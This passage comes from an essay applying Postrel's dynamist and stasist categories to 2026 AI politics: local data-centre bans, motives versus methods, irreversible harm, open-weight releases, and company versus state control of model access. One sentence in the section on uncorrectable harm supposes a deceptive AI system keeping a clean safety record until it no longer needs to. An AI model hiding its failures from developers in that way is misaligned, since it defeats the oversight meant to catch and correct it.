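Most of the voters' reasons had little to do with AI itself. Voters worried about electricity bills, water, noise and land use, and Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door. Mahoney connects the votes to a long campaign by Black environmental groups, which want protection from pollution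 and a say in whether anyone builds a polluting plant near them.

Others do see the votes as being about AI. In a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun described "AI populists", who see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to gather power at everyone else's expense. She thought their anger had mostly gone into protests and votes against data centres, though someone had thrown a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. The populists don't fit obviously into either AFP's camps or Postrel's categories. They want a share of the gains and don't much mind whether an expert or a market provides it.

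Each of the Ohio bans is stasist on its own. The town has fixed the outcome, and a farmer who wants to sell land to a data centre company can't get permission, however quiet the building would be. The Wisconsin measure requires a developer to win an election, which is an unusually literal form of asking permission. A rule closer to Postrel's views would limit a data centre's noise and water use and make its owner pay for new power lines, much like the Los Angeles plan for home businesses. The 25-megawatt limit is slightly closer to this, since it allows small data centres.

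Together, the votes look more dynamist. No central authority chose the result, and the voters knew things about their own wells and roads that an official in Washington wouldn't. Harwood could disagree with Granville, and each town can now see how the other's decision works out. A company that one town turns away can try another. This is close to Postrel's idea of competing rules within a shared framework.

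The argument weakens if every town makes the same choice. Local councils in California made housing scarce across the state, though nobody had decided that it should be, because each council protected its own streets and left the new homes to its neighbours. Local restrictions could make data centres scarce in the same way. Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres. But 40 restrictive results out of 41 overstate the opposition, because more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. Opponents collected signatures where they were strong, and towns that were content with their data centres had no reason to vote.

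### Motive or method

People who apply Postrel's categories disagree about whether to classify people by their motives or their methods, and her book supports both approaches. She defines the two sides by what they value, learning or stability, but many of her examples are rules, which anyone can classify without knowing what the rule-makers valued.

The case for judging motives is that they should predict what a person will want next. Someone who signed the superintelligence statement purely from fear of extinction, and who would be glad to see the prohibition end, has different aims from Conti, who wants to keep the way of life he knows. Calling both stasists hides that difference. The case for judging methods is that everyone has to live under the rule, whatever the motives behind it. Motives are also hard to check and easy to invent for an opponent. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks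 accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", or using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Amodei says that protecting American AI companies from competition has never been his goal, and reading the text of a testing law can't settle what his motives are.

Temperament is an even worse guide than motive. In *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn't feel like choosing options*, Masley (2026) describes himself as upbeat, fond of markets and attracted to unpredictable change, which is a strongly dynamist temperament. He noticed that it inclined him to believe AI would not endanger anyone's survival before he had considered the evidence. He concluded that he had been choosing opinions to suit the sort of person he wanted to be.

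Later conduct would show how much motives matter. If supporters of a ban agreed in advance on a test for ending it, and kept their word when developers passed, their motive would have been a good guide. Similarly, if Anthropic still supported compulsory tests after one of its own models had failed them, Sacks's accusation would look wrong. Until such evidence exists, it is safer to classify a proposal's method than its supporters' motives.

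### Harm that nobody can correct

People also disagree about whether a limit is still stasist if it prevents a mistake that nobody could correct afterwards. Safety advocates can argue that it isn't, because nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. Thierer makes an exception for irreversible and catastrophic harm, which suggests that some of their opponents accept the principle.

The opposite answer is that the categories describe how a society makes decisions, so danger can justify central control but can't make it any less stasist. A government that rations food during a siege may be right to do so, but it is still rationing food. Keeping the label helps keep the drawbacks in view, because people who stop calling a measure stasist may also stop asking who will end it.

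Open weights offer a smaller case that people can study. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from the fact that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, whereas a government that restricts release can later lift the restriction. That seems to favour restriction, but Masnick argues that restriction could also have lasting effects. If a generation of programmers builds on Chinese models because American ones are unavailable, those models could become part of the internet's basic infrastructure, as the free operating system Linux did, and allowing the release of American models later might not reverse that.

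Experience with particular releases would help settle how correctable the harm is. Anthropic warned in September that GLM-5.3, an open model the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August, posed a major risk of cyberattacks. Investigators could count the serious attacks that used it and compare them with the flaws that defenders found and repaired with its help. If the repairs mostly came before the attacks, open release would look like an ordinary experiment. The result might be different for biological risks, for the reason Amodei gives.

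Nobody can test whether the harm from a superintelligence is correctable by releasing one. The closest evidence is how fast developers notice smaller failures, and OpenAI's two-week delay in July 2026 was not encouraging. If developers promptly caught and corrected such failures over several generations of models, that would be a reason to treat the danger as correctable, although a sufficiently deceptive system could produce the same record until it no longer needed to. Evidence can show whether a harm is beyond correction, but whether to call the limit stasist depends on how one defines the word.

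### Companies and towns as authorities

The last disagreement is about whether control by a company or a town counts the same as control by a national government. Anthropic and OpenAI had been choosing which organisations could use their most powerful models for cybersecurity. In July 2026, the White House began to make that choice itself, according to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), though an official denied that it approves releases. A hospital that wants to search its own network for weaknesses is affected in much the same way whether a company or an official refuses it access.

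One answer is that only a state can forbid people to go elsewhere. A customer refused by Anthropic can ask OpenAI, and a builder refused by Piqua can ask the next town, so neither refusal prevents the experiment. Libertarians usually reason this way, and Postrel's example of Bob Jones University and Berkeley supports this view.

The other answer is that Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge applies to anyone who decides for a great many people. A company with no serious rival would know as little about its customers' circumstances as a ministry would. People who agree on little else worry about a few companies controlling AI. AI Now is among them, and the signatories of the open-weights letter warn against leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". Duncan (2026), a software engineer, fears in the essay *Who Owns the Machines?* that a handful of companies will use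 talk of extinction to lock everyone else out. The Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* makes the related argument that activists need tools that an authoritarian government can't take away.

The best evidence for either answer would be how easily people can leave. *Media Monitor* reports that the eight highest-ranked models on one leaderboard were all closed in October 2026, but that open models trailed them by only a few months. While that lasts, a customer whom every closed laboratory turns away can wait a few months for a comparable open model, which is inconvenient but not much like a ban. If the gap grew to several years, private control would be harder to distinguish from state control. For data centres, the relevant figure is how many suitable sites are left after each round of votes. It would also be useful evidence if a town that had banned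 them voted again after seeing lower taxes or steady electricity bills in a place like Harwood.
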